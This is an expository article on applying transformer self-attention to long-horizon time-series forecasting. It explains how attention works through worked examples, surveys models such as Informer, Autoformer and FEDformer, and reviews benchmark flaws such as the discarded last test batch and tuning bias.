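# Self-attention for long-horizon time-series forecasting, and the evidence on its limits

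## The forecasting task and how self-attention works

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a city's hourly electricity use or the weekly count of influenza cases. Forecasting means estimating the next values from those already known. Statisticians have long done this with weighted sums of recent values, and machine-learning researchers later turned to recurrent neural networks, which read a series one step at a time. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, a network for translating text that uses self-attention to relate all positions of a sequence to one another instead of reading them step by step. Within two years researchers were applying it to numerical series, mostly to predict far ahead. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) questioned whether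 the transformer suits this task at all, and researchers have debated the question since.

### From a lookback window to a horizon

The model receives the last L values of a series, called the lookback window, and predicts the next H values, called the horizon. This is a regression problem because the inputs and targets are numbers. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series* (Krupakar and Kandappan, 2025) describes how training examples come from sliding a window along the historical record, with each position giving one input of L values and one target of H values. A record of n steps yields n − L − H + 1 examples, which overlap heavily. Electricity, a common benchmark, has 26,304 hourly steps for each of 321 parallel series. With L = 336 (two weeks) and H = 96 (four days), each series would give 25,873 examples before any data is set aside for testing. Training adjusts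 the model's parameters to reduce the average squared difference between forecast and target.

A model can forecast H future values from the window in two basic ways. In recursive forecasting, the model predicts only the next value. That prediction is added to the window as if it were an observation, the oldest value is dropped, and the same model runs again until it has produced H values. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) describes this as the oldest and most intuitive strategy. Direct forecasting predicts every future step from observed values only.

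"Direct" means slightly different things in the statistical and neural forecasting literatures. In *Stratify* (2024), which follows the statistical usage, a direct forecast needs H separate models, one for each step ahead. Neural forecasters usually have a single network with H outputs, and Zeng and colleagues use the term in that sense. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) uses an intermediate scheme, block-wise recursion, in which the model predicts several steps at once, takes the block back as input and repeats. The choice matters because recursion feeds a model's errors back into its input, while a direct model is tied to the horizon it was trained for.

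### Naive forecasts, the linear baseline and the AR(p) process

The naive forecast repeats the last observed value for all H steps. It is the right forecast for a random walk, a series that moves at each step by a random amount with mean zero, because past values don't help predict the direction of the next move. If the steps have a nonzero mean α, the forecast adds α for every step ahead, as the Duke University course page *Simple forecasting models* explains. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last full cycle instead. For hourly data with a daily cycle, the forecasts for 3 p.m. tomorrow and 3 p.m. the day after are both the value at 3 p.m. today.

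A linear baseline predicts each future step as a fixed weighted sum of the values in the lookback window. Zeng and colleagues write it as X̂ = WX, where X holds the L past values of one variable and W is a table of weights with H rows and L columns. For L = 336 and H = 96, W has 32,256 weights, which are shared across all variables in the dataset. Each row of W is a separate regression for one future step, so the baseline is a direct forecaster that never feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. It can also reproduce both naive forecasts if each row has a single 1, in the column for either the last value or the matching hour of the last day, and zeros everywhere else.

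The standard theoretical test case is the autoregressive process of order p, or AR(p), in which each value is a fixed linear combination of the previous p values plus noise:

xₜ₊₁ = ρ₁xₜ + ρ₂xₜ₋₁ + … + ρₚxₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + εₜ₊₁

Here the ρ's are constants and the ε's are independent random shocks with mean zero. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, add the usual stability condition, that all roots of the polynomial 1 − ρ₁z − … − ρₚzᵖ lie outside the unit circle. For p = 1 this just means that ρ₁ is between −1 and 1, and it keeps the series fluctuating around a constant mean with a constant variance. (The random walk has ρ₁ = 1 and narrowly fails the condition.)

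If p = 1, ρ₁ = 0.8 and the last observed value is 10, a recursive forecaster that uses the true ρ₁ predicts 8 for the first step, then uses that 8 to predict 6.4 for the second. A direct forecaster has a separate weight for the second step, 0.8² = 0.64, and predicts 6.4 directly from the 10. For any p, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error at each horizon is a fixed weighted sum of the last p values. A linear baseline with L ≥ p can therefore represent the best forecast of an AR(p) process exactly, so an advantage of attention is hard to demonstrate on such a process.

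### Tokens and patches

Attention compares tokens. Each token is a vector that represents one time step, one patch (a block of consecutive time steps) or one whole variable.

The early forecasting transformers mostly used one token per time step. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argued that a single time step, unlike a word, has no meaning of its own. They built PatchTST, a transformer whose tokens are patches of 16 steps, with a new patch starting every 8 steps. After the model pads the end of the window with copies of the last value, 336 steps become 42 patches. A learned matrix turns the 16 numbers in each patch into a longer vector, which serves as the token. Attention computes one score for every pair of tokens, so using patches cuts the number of scores per head from 112,896 to 1,764.

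Attention can also compare variables. In the inverted design that Krupakar and Kandappan describe, each variable's whole history becomes one token, so attention compares, say, temperature with humidity rather than one day with another.

### One attention head, step by step

Stack the N tokens as the rows of a matrix X. An attention head multiplies X by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors for each token:

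Q = XW^Q, K = XW^K, V = XW^V

The rows of Q are the queries, the rows of K are the keys, and the rows of V are the values. These values are vectors inside the network, not the values of the time series. The head computes a weighted average of the value vectors, using the queries and keys only to determine the weights.

The head first scores each pair of tokens i and j by taking the dot product of query i with key j and dividing it by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The division helps training. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so without the division, long vectors would produce large scores. As Vaswani and colleagues suspected, large scores push the next operation into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls.

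That operation is the softmax. It replaces each score by its exponential and divides by the sum of the exponentials in the same row, so that the weights belonging to each query are positive and add up to one. Theoretical work often leaves the softmax out, because the resulting "linear attention" is much easier to analyse; Zhou and colleagues do so. The head finally forms, for each token, the weighted sum of all value vectors. In one line:

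Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For example, suppose we cut the series 2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 into three patches of two readings each: A = (2, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 0). For simplicity, assume all three learned matrices are the identity, so each patch is its own query, key and value. Then d = 2 and √d ≈ 1.414.

For the query from C, the dot products with A, B and C are 2, 0 and 1. Division by 1.414 gives 1.414, 0 and 0.707. Their exponentials are 4.113, 1 and 2.028, which sum to 7.141, and dividing by that sum gives the weights 0.576, 0.140 and 0.284. The output for C is

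0.576 × (2, 0) + 0.140 × (0, 1) + 0.284 × (1, 0) = (1.436, 0.140)

The same steps for the other two queries complete the picture:

| Query | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.768 | 0.045 | 0.187 | (1.723, 0.045) |
| B | 0.248 | 0.503 | 0.248 | (0.745, 0.503) |
| C | 0.576 | 0.140 | 0.284 | (1.436, 0.140) |

C puts twice as much weight on A as on itself because the dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, and A is longer than C. In a trained network, the matrices W^Q and W^K determine what counts as a match.

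The outputs also stay within the range of the inputs. No first coordinate in the last column exceeds 2, the largest first coordinate among the patches, and no set of scores could change that. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) states the general property that the output is always a weighted average of the value vectors, so the operation interpolates between them. This limit applies only to the averaging step, since the matrix W^V and the layers that follow can stretch or shift the result.

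The linear baseline, WX, gives the reading from 24 hours ago the same weight in every window, whereas an attention head computes its weights from the contents of the tokens, so they vary from window to window.

### Why attention needs a position encoding

Swapping the first two patches changes the series to 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0 but leaves the output for C at (1.436, 0.140), because each score depends only on the contents of two tokens and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In general, reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance. The output of a linear baseline can change when its inputs are reordered, because each weight applies to a particular position in the window.

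Most transformers fix this with a position encoding. In the simplest version, the model adds to each token a vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Irani and Metsis (2025) write this as X′ = X + P in *Positional Encoding in Transformer-Based Time Series Models*. Suppose the vectors for the first, second and third places in the example are (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0). The weight that C puts on A becomes 0.47 when the patches are in the order A, B, C, and 0.66 when they are in the order B, A, C, because it now depends on A's position as well as its content.

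Vaswani and colleagues built their position vectors from sines and cosines of many wavelengths. They chose these functions because, for any fixed distance k, the vector for position t + k is a linear function of the vector for position t, which they expected to make relative positions easy to learn. PatchTST learns one vector for each patch position during training. Relative encodings change the attention scores rather than the tokens, for instance by subtracting an amount proportional to the distance between two tokens.

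Order can also enter the model in other ways. The readings inside a patch keep their order because the matrix that embeds the patch has a separate weight for each one. Zhou and colleagues similarly give their attention layers overlapping columns of consecutive values, with no position encoding. A causal mask also breaks permutation equivariance, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out. The mask sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) studies how masked transformers come to represent position without explicit encoding. When the tokens are whole variables, permutation equivariance does no harm because the order of variables in a dataset has no meaning.

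Zeng and colleagues doubt that such repairs are enough. They argue that attention inevitably loses some temporal information even with position encodings, and that order carries most of the meaning in numerical series, unlike in text.

### The other parts of a transformer

A transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices, then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with d = 64. This multi-head attention is one part of a transformer block, which the network repeats several times. The original transformer had six blocks in its encoder, the half that reads the input.

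A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes a correction to the tokens rather than replacing them. A normalisation step then rescales the result. Next, a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token by a matrix, sets negative numbers in the result to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. This layer also has a residual connection. Within the block, only attention moves information between tokens.

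After the last block, an output layer turns the tokens into a forecast. In PatchTST, this layer joins the 42 final token vectors into one vector and computes each of the H future steps as a weighted sum of that vector's entries. PatchTST also applies instance normalisation. It subtracts each input window's mean and divides by the window's standard deviation before any other processing, then reverses both steps on the forecast.

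This output layer also combines information across time, using fixed weights for each position, much as the linear baseline does. If the attention and feed-forward layers of PatchTST contributed nothing, the residual connections would still carry every patch to the output layer. Normalisation aside, the forecast would then be a fixed weighted sum of the lookback window plus a constant. Such a transformer can therefore forecast without attention, so its accuracy alone does not measure how much the attention layers contribute.

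## Why attention was expected to capture long-range dependence

Hourly electricity demand follows a weekly cycle as well as a daily one, so a good clue to the next hour is often the reading from 168 hours earlier. A recurrent network reads the window one value at a time and keeps what it retains in a state vector of fixed size. The old reading has to survive about 168 updates of that state before it can influence the forecast. An attention layer can draw on it in a single weighted sum. Researchers expected transformers to forecast far ahead largely because of this difference. (A recurrent network reads its input step by step, while recursive forecasting produces the output step by step. Many recurrent forecasters do both.)

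### The path-length argument

Vaswani and colleagues compared the layers by path length, the number of operations a signal passes through between two positions in a sequence. The longest path grows in proportion to the sequence length L in a recurrent layer and stays constant in an attention layer. During training, the gradient, which determines how each parameter changes, travels back along the same path, so a long path weakens learning as well as recall. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* likewise argues that attention lets gradients flow between distant positions without fading in the states between them.

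If each recurrent step keeps 98% of a signal, 62% remains after 24 steps but only about 3% after 168. With hourly data, the network can therefore learn the daily cycle much more easily than the weekly one. A factor slightly above one is no better, since 1.02 per step multiplies the signal by 28 over a week. To keep half the signal for a week, the network must retain 99.6% at every step. The LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that LSTM language models use about 200 words or word pieces of context but sharply distinguish only the nearest 50.

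Attention can reach any reading in one step but still give it little weight. If all scores are equal, each of 168 readings gets a weight of 0.6%, less than the 3% that survives in the recurrent example. For one reading to take half the total weight, its score must exceed the others by about 5.1. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that averaging blurs the result, and used several heads to counteract this. Attention's advantage is that distance itself does not reduce a reading's weight, so training can raise the weight on a reading 168 steps back in the same way as the weight on the latest one.

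Attention weights also depend on the content of the input. If Monday is a public holiday and its morning readings look like a Sunday's, an attention head can shift weight from last Monday to last Sunday. Attention layers train faster too, because they compute all their scores at once, while a recurrent layer must compute its 167th state before its 168th.

Attention differs from the linear baseline only in its content-dependent weights. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that a fully connected layer has the same maximum path length as self-attention. The linear baseline is such a layer. It also trains in parallel, and with L ≥ 168 hourly readings it has a separate weight for the reading from a week ago.

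### The cost of comparing every pair

With one token per time step, an attention head computes L² scores for a window of L steps. That is 9,216 scores for L = 96 and 518,400 for L = 720, so a window 7.5 times as long needs about 56 times as many.

At these lengths, memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that the work grows as L²d in an attention layer and as Ld² in a recurrent one, where d is here the length of the token vectors. With their d of 512, attention needs less arithmetic than recurrence for any window under 512 steps. But at four bytes per score, eight heads and 32 windows per training batch, the attention scores of one layer take up about 530 megabytes at L = 720.

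Recent forecasting models mostly avoid the problem by using patches as tokens, along with better software. *MoHETS* (Ortigossa, Lutsker and Segal, 2026) combines patches with FlashAttention-2, which computes attention with memory traffic that grows linearly with the number of tokens. Between 2019 and 2022, when most forecasting transformers still used single time steps as tokens, designers instead changed the attention step.

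### LogTrans and Informer: fewer comparisons

Li and colleagues proposed the model now usually called LogTrans. In each layer, a time step attends only to itself and to the steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … places back. At L = 720 that means at most 11 scores per step, or 7,920 per head. Information from other distances arrives through several layers. For example, a reading from 168 steps back can travel in jumps of 128, 32 and 8. Li and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1 layers are enough to connect every step to all earlier ones. The longest path therefore grows with the logarithm of L instead of staying constant.

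LogTrans also lets attention compare the shapes of curves instead of single values. When an attention head compares single values, a demand reading of 60 on a rising morning curve looks identical to a reading of 60 on a falling evening curve. LogTrans computes each query and key from several consecutive readings with a convolution, a small sliding set of weights. This reduced the error by up to 9% on hourly road-traffic data but made little difference on hourly electricity data.

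Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informer*, chose the comparisons by content instead of distance. They observed that a few query–key pairs carry most of the attention weight, and that many queries spread their weight almost evenly. Informer scores each query qᵢ by how far its largest match stands above its average match:

M̄(qᵢ, K) = maxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) − meanⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d)

Informer estimates this from a random sample of pairs, then computes full attention only for the top 5 ln L queries. At L = 720, that means 33 queries and about 24,000 scores. The other 687 queries receive a plain average of the values. Informer also halves the sequence length between layers.

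Informer's third change is to forecast all future steps in one pass, which makes it a direct forecaster. The original transformer generates one step at a time, feeding each output back in. Informer's decoder, the part that produces the forecast, instead receives a recent stretch of the series followed by placeholders that hold only the time stamps of the future steps, and it fills in all the placeholders together.

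### Autoformer and FEDformer: periodicity built in

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autoformer*, argued that sparse attention between single time steps discards information, and that overlapping patterns hide the real dependencies in a long series. Autoformer therefore splits the series repeatedly inside the network into a moving average, which serves as the trend, and a remainder that holds the seasonal pattern. It then replaces attention with a step called Auto-Correlation, which compares the whole series with a delayed copy of itself:

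R(τ) = (1/L) Σₜ xₜxₜ₋τ

For the series 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, wrapped around at the ends, R is 0 at delays of 1 and 2 but 1.33 at a delay of 3, the length of the cycle. The model selects delays with high R, shifts the series by each and averages the shifted copies, giving more weight to those with higher R. A fast Fourier transform computes R for all delays at once, in time that grows as L log L. The weights still depend on the window's content, but each applies to an entire delay rather than to one pair of time steps. Wu and colleagues reported a 38% relative improvement in accuracy across six benchmarks.

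In *FEDformer*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2022) moved the computation to the frequency domain, where the Fourier transform represents a series as a sum of waves. A series with a few strong cycles needs only a few waves. FEDformer keeps a fixed number of frequencies, so its computation grows only in proportion to L. It picks them at random because keeping only low frequencies could lose abrupt changes linked to important events, while keeping all of them risks fitting noise in the training data (overfitting). Zhou, Ma and colleagues proved that a random choice preserves nearly as much information as the best low-rank summary of the data if the series share enough structure. They reported errors 14.8% below the previous best for multivariate forecasting and 22.6% below for single series.

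In the Fourier version of FEDformer, the block that replaces self-attention multiplies selected frequencies of the input by learned numbers that are the same for every window, then transforms the result back. This is a fixed linear filter. It doesn't compare queries with keys, so it lacks the content-dependent weights that distinguish attention from a linear layer. FEDformer keeps a form of attention only where the decoder attends to the encoded input. The fixed filter did not hurt accuracy in an ablation, a test that swaps one component at a time. On ETTm1, a record of temperatures in electrical transformers taken every 15 minutes, a variant that used frequency-domain attention both there and in place of self-attention had a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.534 at a horizon of 96 steps. With the fixed filter in place of self-attention, the error was 0.379. On the related dataset ETTm2, the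 two variants had nearly equal errors.

*FreqLite* (2026) goes further, using frequencies only to split the series into bands and forecasting each band with a plain linear layer.

### What Informer's results showed

Informer's results greatly strengthened the case for transformers in long-horizon forecasting. On single series, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues reported that its MSE was 26.8% lower than that of LSTMa, an LSTM with added attention, at a horizon of 168 steps, 52.4% lower at 336 and 60.1% lower at 720. They attributed the improvement to Informer's shorter network path. Compared with the LSTM-based DeepAR and the statistical models ARIMA and Prophet, Informer reduced MSE by an average of 49.3%, 61.1% and 65.1% at those horizons.

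Path length was not the only difference between these models. Zeng and colleagues later objected that most of the older baselines forecast recursively and so accumulate errors, whereas Informer forecasts all steps at once. The results for hourly transformer temperatures (the dataset ETTh1) at a horizon of 720 fit that objection:

| Model | How it produces the forecast | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Informer with full attention | One pass | 0.257 |
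| Informer | One pass | 0.269 |
| LogTrans with Informer's decoder | One pass | 0.273 |
| DeepAR | Recursive | 0.658 |
| ARIMA | Recursive | 0.659 |
| LSTMa | Recursive | 0.683 |
| Reformer, another sparse-attention transformer | Recursive | 2.112 |
| Prophet | Extrapolates a fitted curve | 2.735 |

The three attention models that forecast in one pass have almost the same error, while Reformer, which also uses attention, does worse than the LSTMs. Reformer's attention also differs from Informer's, but a second experiment changed only the decoding. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that, at a horizon of 480, a version of Informer had an MSE of 0.198 when it forecast in one pass and 0.392 when it decoded step by step. This gap is about half of Informer's margin over LSTMa at horizons of 336 and 720, and path length cannot explain it because the encoder's attention was the same. At a horizon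 of 336, the step-by-step version was slightly better, with an MSE of 0.201 against 0.207.

The electricity results fit the path-length account poorly. DeepAR, a recurrent model that forecasts recursively, beat Informer at every horizon up to 336 hours. At one week, for example, its error was 0.315, compared with 0.447 for Informer. Informer led only at 720 and 960 hours.

### Reach and useful information

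A short path to the distant past helps only if the distant past holds information that the recent past lacks. In an AR(p) process it holds none, because once the last p values are known, earlier ones cannot improve the forecast. In an AR(1) process with ρ₁ = 0.98, for example, the value 168 steps ago still has a correlation of about 0.03 with the present value, but all of its influence has passed through the values in between. Forecasts of this process are therefore no worse when a recurrent network's memory of old readings decays by 2% per step.

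Li and colleagues tested long-range dependence with artificial series. Each series starts with two 12-step waves of random heights A₁ and A₂. A stretch of waves with an unrelated height follows, and the final 24 steps have the height max(A₁, A₂). To predict those steps, a model must use the first two waves. They varied the history before the forecast from 24 to 192 steps and compared a transformer with DeepAR, each with three layers. Both did very well at 24 steps. From 96 steps on, DeepAR's accuracy dropped sharply while the transformer's held.

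This is good evidence that attention has the longer reach, but it doesn't show that the task needs attention. The markers are always in the same positions, so a model with fixed weights can read both heights. The heights are uniform between 0 and 60, and the best linear estimate of the larger one is (A₁ + A₂)/2 + 10, which accounts for 75% of its variance. Explaining the remaining 25% requires a nonlinear model, but not necessarily one with attention.

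In hourly data with a weekly cycle, the reading from a week ago is always 168 steps back, so a model can find it by position without searching by content. *FreDo* (2022) reports that a simple baseline built on periodicity, with no trained parameters, performed comparably to a state-of-the-art transformer on various datasets.

| Series | Where the useful past lies | What can reach it |
|---|---|---|
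| AR(p) process | The last p values | A linear baseline with L ≥ p |
| Hourly demand with a weekly cycle | 168 steps back in every window | A linear baseline with L ≥ 168 |
| The test by Li and colleagues | The first 24 steps of every window | Fixed weights, followed by a nonlinear step |
| A marker whose place varies | A different place in each window | Weights that depend on content |

Attention has its clearest advantage in the last row. An example is a machine whose next fault resembles an earlier one, with no fixed interval between them. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed, so they suit such a series.

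The benefit of longer reach varies across real datasets. Li and colleagues trained full-attention models on about three days of history and on eight days, enough to include the same hour of the previous week. They measured error as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values. On road traffic, where weekdays and weekends differ strongly, the longer window reduced this error from 0.161 to 0.147. On electricity demand, it reduced the error only from 0.083 to 0.082. With the convolutional queries and keys, however, the reductions were 7% for traffic and 5% for electricity, so the contrast between the datasets depends partly on the model. Informer's gains from extra history were also modest. Extending its input from 720 to 2,880 hours lowered the MSE of a 720-hour forecast of electrical transformer temperature from 0.271 to 0.257.

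The main comparisons for Autoformer and FEDformer barely tested long-range dependence. On most datasets they used an input of 96 steps, which is four days of hourly data. That is too short to include the same hour of the previous week, so any information about the weekly cycle had to come from elsewhere, such as calendar inputs.

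## How accuracy beyond the training data is measured

A forecast can go beyond a model's training data in time, length or value. Suppose a model is trained on one year of a city's hourly electricity demand, which varies between 200 and 800 megawatts, and always predicts the next 96 hours from the previous 336. Predicting demand in the following spring is extrapolation in time. Predicting 720 hours, or using the previous 1,000 as input, is extrapolation in length. Predicting a heat wave in which demand reaches 900 megawatts is extrapolation in value. A forecast for a later year requires extrapolation in value only if demand has moved outside the original range, as it eventually will if it grows steadily.

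The standard benchmarks test extrapolation to later dates but not to longer horizons because, as *To See Far, Look Close* points out, researchers conventionally train a model for exactly the horizon on which they test it. In the experiments of *DAM* (2024), each competing method needed 40 separately trained versions, one for every combination of dataset and horizon. A low error at H = 720 shows that a model can learn to predict 720 steps from examples of that length. It is not evidence that a model trained on 96 steps could continue to 720.

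These benchmarks test extrapolation in value only when a test period happens to contain unusual readings, and the average error mixes those readings with ordinary ones. *DBCM* (2026) notes that standard test periods often differ only mildly from the training data. It uses a harder test, TTFBench, which adds trends, seasonal waves, abrupt regime changes and noise to the test data but not to the training or validation data.

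*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead corrupts the lookback window, for example by simulating a failing sensor, and tests how well models still predict the true future values. Across 21 models, those with lower error on clean data tended to be less robust, and the model with the second-lowest clean error performed worst on corrupted data. The method places each artificial fault where forecasts depend most on the input, so the results measure vulnerability more than typical accuracy.

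### The standard protocol

*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) traces the usual test procedure to Informer. Informer's forecast horizons varied by dataset, but Autoformer used 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and most later papers kept those four. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes the current procedure.

Researchers first split each record in time order. The earliest part is used for training, the next for validation and the last for testing, in proportions of 60/20/20 for the ETT datasets of electricity transformer temperatures and 70/10/20 for the others. A random split would be misleading because windows overlap, so a test window could share all but one of its values with a training window.

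Next, researchers subtract each variable's training-period mean and divide by its training-period standard deviation. Using only training statistics keeps information about the future out of the inputs. They then train the model on the sliding windows and keep the version with the lowest validation error. Finally, they report the error averaged over all test windows and variables, and often over the four forecast horizons too.

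The same number of steps covers very different lengths of time, and the test periods hold few long stretches that do not overlap:

| Dataset | Variables | Time step | 720 steps cover | Separate 720-step spans in the test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 | 1 hour | 30 days | 4 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 | 15 minutes | 7.5 days | 16 |
| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 5 days | 14 |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 30 days | 7 |
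| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 30 days | 4 |
| Exchange | 8 | 1 day | 720 days | 2 |

### Error measures

The protocol reports MSE and MAE, the mean absolute error, on the standardised scale. If an electrical transformer's oil temperature had a standard deviation of 8 degrees in the training period, an MSE of 0.25 would correspond to a root-mean-square error of 4 degrees. A constant forecast at the training mean has an MSE of about 1 if the test period resembles the training period. On Traffic, Ait Yahia and colleagues measured an MSE of 1.217 at H = 96 for a seasonal naive forecast that uses a daily cycle and so ignores the difference between weekdays and weekends.

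The forecast that minimises MSE can differ from the one that minimises MAE. If the next value will be 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, forecasting the mean, 3, minimises expected squared error, while forecasting the median, 0, minimises expected absolute error.

Neither measure allows a fair average over series with different units or different amounts of noise. The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, divides the forecast's error by the error of a naive forecast on the known part of the series. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, write it for T known values and a seasonal period m as

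MASE = [(1/H) Σₕ |y_T₊ₕ − ŷ_T₊ₕ|] / [(1/(T − m)) Σₜ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|]

where h runs from 1 to H, t runs from m + 1 to T, and m = 1 for a series without a seasonal cycle. With m = 1, the denominator is the average change from one step to the next, however long the horizon. A MASE above 1 therefore does not mean that a forecast is worse than the naive one. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, the naive forecast is the best possible, yet its errors grow with the square root of the distance. Its MASE over 12 steps is about 2.4.

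Some benchmarks remove this effect by dividing a model's MASE by the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast on the same task. *It's TIME* (2026) does this for 50 datasets and combines the ratios with a geometric mean, so halving the error on one task offsets doubling it on another.

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible values, usually as quantiles. The pinball loss scores a forecast q of the quantile at level τ against the actual value y:

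loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

If the forecast for the 90% quantile is 50, the quantile loss is 9 when the actual value is 60 and 1 when it is 40. Because of this asymmetry, forecasting the true quantile gives the lowest loss on average. Ebrahim and colleagues average the loss over the nine levels from 10% to 90% and divide by the denominator of MASE. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average quantile loss over all levels between 0 and 1. It equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on a single value, so it extends MAE to probabilistic forecasts.

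### What 2,161 test windows contain

A long-horizon score can rest on little independent evidence, as with ETTh1. The protocol splits 20 months of the record, counted as 30 days each, into 8,640 hours for training, 2,880 for validation and 2,880 for testing. At H = 720, the test period holds 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161 overlapping windows. The lookback length does not affect this number because the past values for the first test window come from the validation period.

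Each training window's lookback and horizon must both fit inside the training period. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) lists 8,033 training windows and 2,785 test windows for ETTh1, which match a lookback of 512 and a horizon of 96. The same settings leave 69 training windows and two validation windows for a weekly influenza record. The two validation windows share 95 of their 96 target weeks, so they are a poor basis for choosing between versions of a model.

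Neighbouring test windows at H = 720 share 719 of their 720 target hours, and only four windows fit into the test period without overlap. The average also weights the hours unequally, because the first and last hours of the test period each appear in one window, while every hour from the 720th to the 2,161st appears in 720.

One model beating another on all four separate spans would still be weak evidence that it is better. If the spans are independent, two equally good models would produce a sweep in one direction or the other one time in eight. Training each model from several random starting points does not strengthen the evidence, because it measures the randomness of training and the test period stays the same. Having seven variables does not give seven times the evidence, because they all describe the same electrical transformer over the same months. A four-month test also cannot show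 how accurate a model is over a full year.

### The discarded last batch

Programs process test windows in groups called batches. Informer's code discarded the last batch if it was incomplete, and many later projects inherited this setting. With 2,161 windows, it discards 17 at a batch size of 32 and 113 at a batch size of 512. The reported error therefore depends on the batch size, which should affect only speed and memory.

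Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, measured the effect on ETTh2, whose test period is also 2,880 hours long:

| Test batch size | PatchTST | FEDformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing discarded) | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.487 |
| 32 | 0.414 | 0.408 | 0.483 |
| 64 | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.473 |
| 512 | 0.348 | 0.374 | 0.425 |

DLinear is a linear baseline by Zeng and colleagues that splits the series into a trend and a remainder. PatchTST and FEDformer swap ranks when the batch size changes from 32 to 64, and PatchTST's error falls by 17% in total. The discarded windows come from the end of the test period. They must have been harder to forecast than average, since every model's error falls without them.

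Some projects have corrected the code. When Ait Yahia and colleagues inspected 16 official code repositories in September 2026, DLinear's had been changed to keep every window, but those for FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch still discarded the last batch by default. So did RTSF's, which predates the bug report. The xPatch project documents that it discards the batch to match older published results, and it points readers to scores computed without discarding. A table that combines old and new results can therefore compare models on different test windows.

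### Lookback length, tuning and the choice of datasets

Lookback length can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged published results for CycleNet-Linear, a linear forecaster with a learned repeating cycle. On Traffic, its average MSE falls by 0.080, from 0.486 with a 96-hour lookback to 0.406 with a 720-hour lookback. Among six models compared on the same dataset with a 720-hour lookback, the best and worst differ by only 0.032. Much of the gain from the longer lookback comes from the weekly cycle, which 96 hours do not cover. A longer lookback does not always help, since CycleNet-Linear does best on ETTh1 with 336 hours.

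Abdelmalak (2025) observes in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* that many papers compare models using an input window of 96 steps. Giving every model this same window favours those that need little history. Zeng and colleagues had warned that their linear models underfit with windows shorter than 336 steps.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tested how far such choices determine the winner. They compared five models that had led a popular benchmark:

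- DLinear
- PatchTST
- iTransformer, which uses whole variables as tokens
- TimeXer, which applies attention to both patches and variables
- TimeMixer, which uses no attention

The study covered 14 datasets from energy, economics, transport, health and the environment. An automatic search of up to 40 trials chose the settings, including a lookback between 96 and 512 steps. The team then trained the model with those settings from three random seeds. In all, they trained more than 3,500 networks.

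The newer models won most comparisons in the papers that introduced them. TimeMixer, for example, had the lowest MSE in 81% of cases, even when its developers tuned the competing models. When Brigato and colleagues tuned five models equally, the average ranks by MSE ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, whereas five equally good models would each average 3.

A single dataset could greatly change a model's average error. Over all 14 datasets, iTransformer's average MSE was 0.57, compared with 0.71 for TimeXer, 0.74 for PatchTST and 0.80 for DLinear. Almost all of this lead came from MotorImagery, a dataset with unusually large errors. Without it, the four averages were between 0.48 and 0.51, and iTransformer's was still the lowest. TimeMixer's average was useless because training failed to converge on Exchange, where its mean MSE over the seeds was 33,705 and its best was about 1.4.

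The model with the lowest average error on six datasets also depended on the choice of horizons. It was TimeXer when either the 96-step or 192-step horizon was left out, DLinear when 336 was left out, and iTransformer when 720 was left out. Tuning reduced DLinear's MSE on Weather at H = 96 from 0.198 to 0.168, or by 15%, so a new model could appear to beat DLinear comfortably just because nobody had tuned DLinear.

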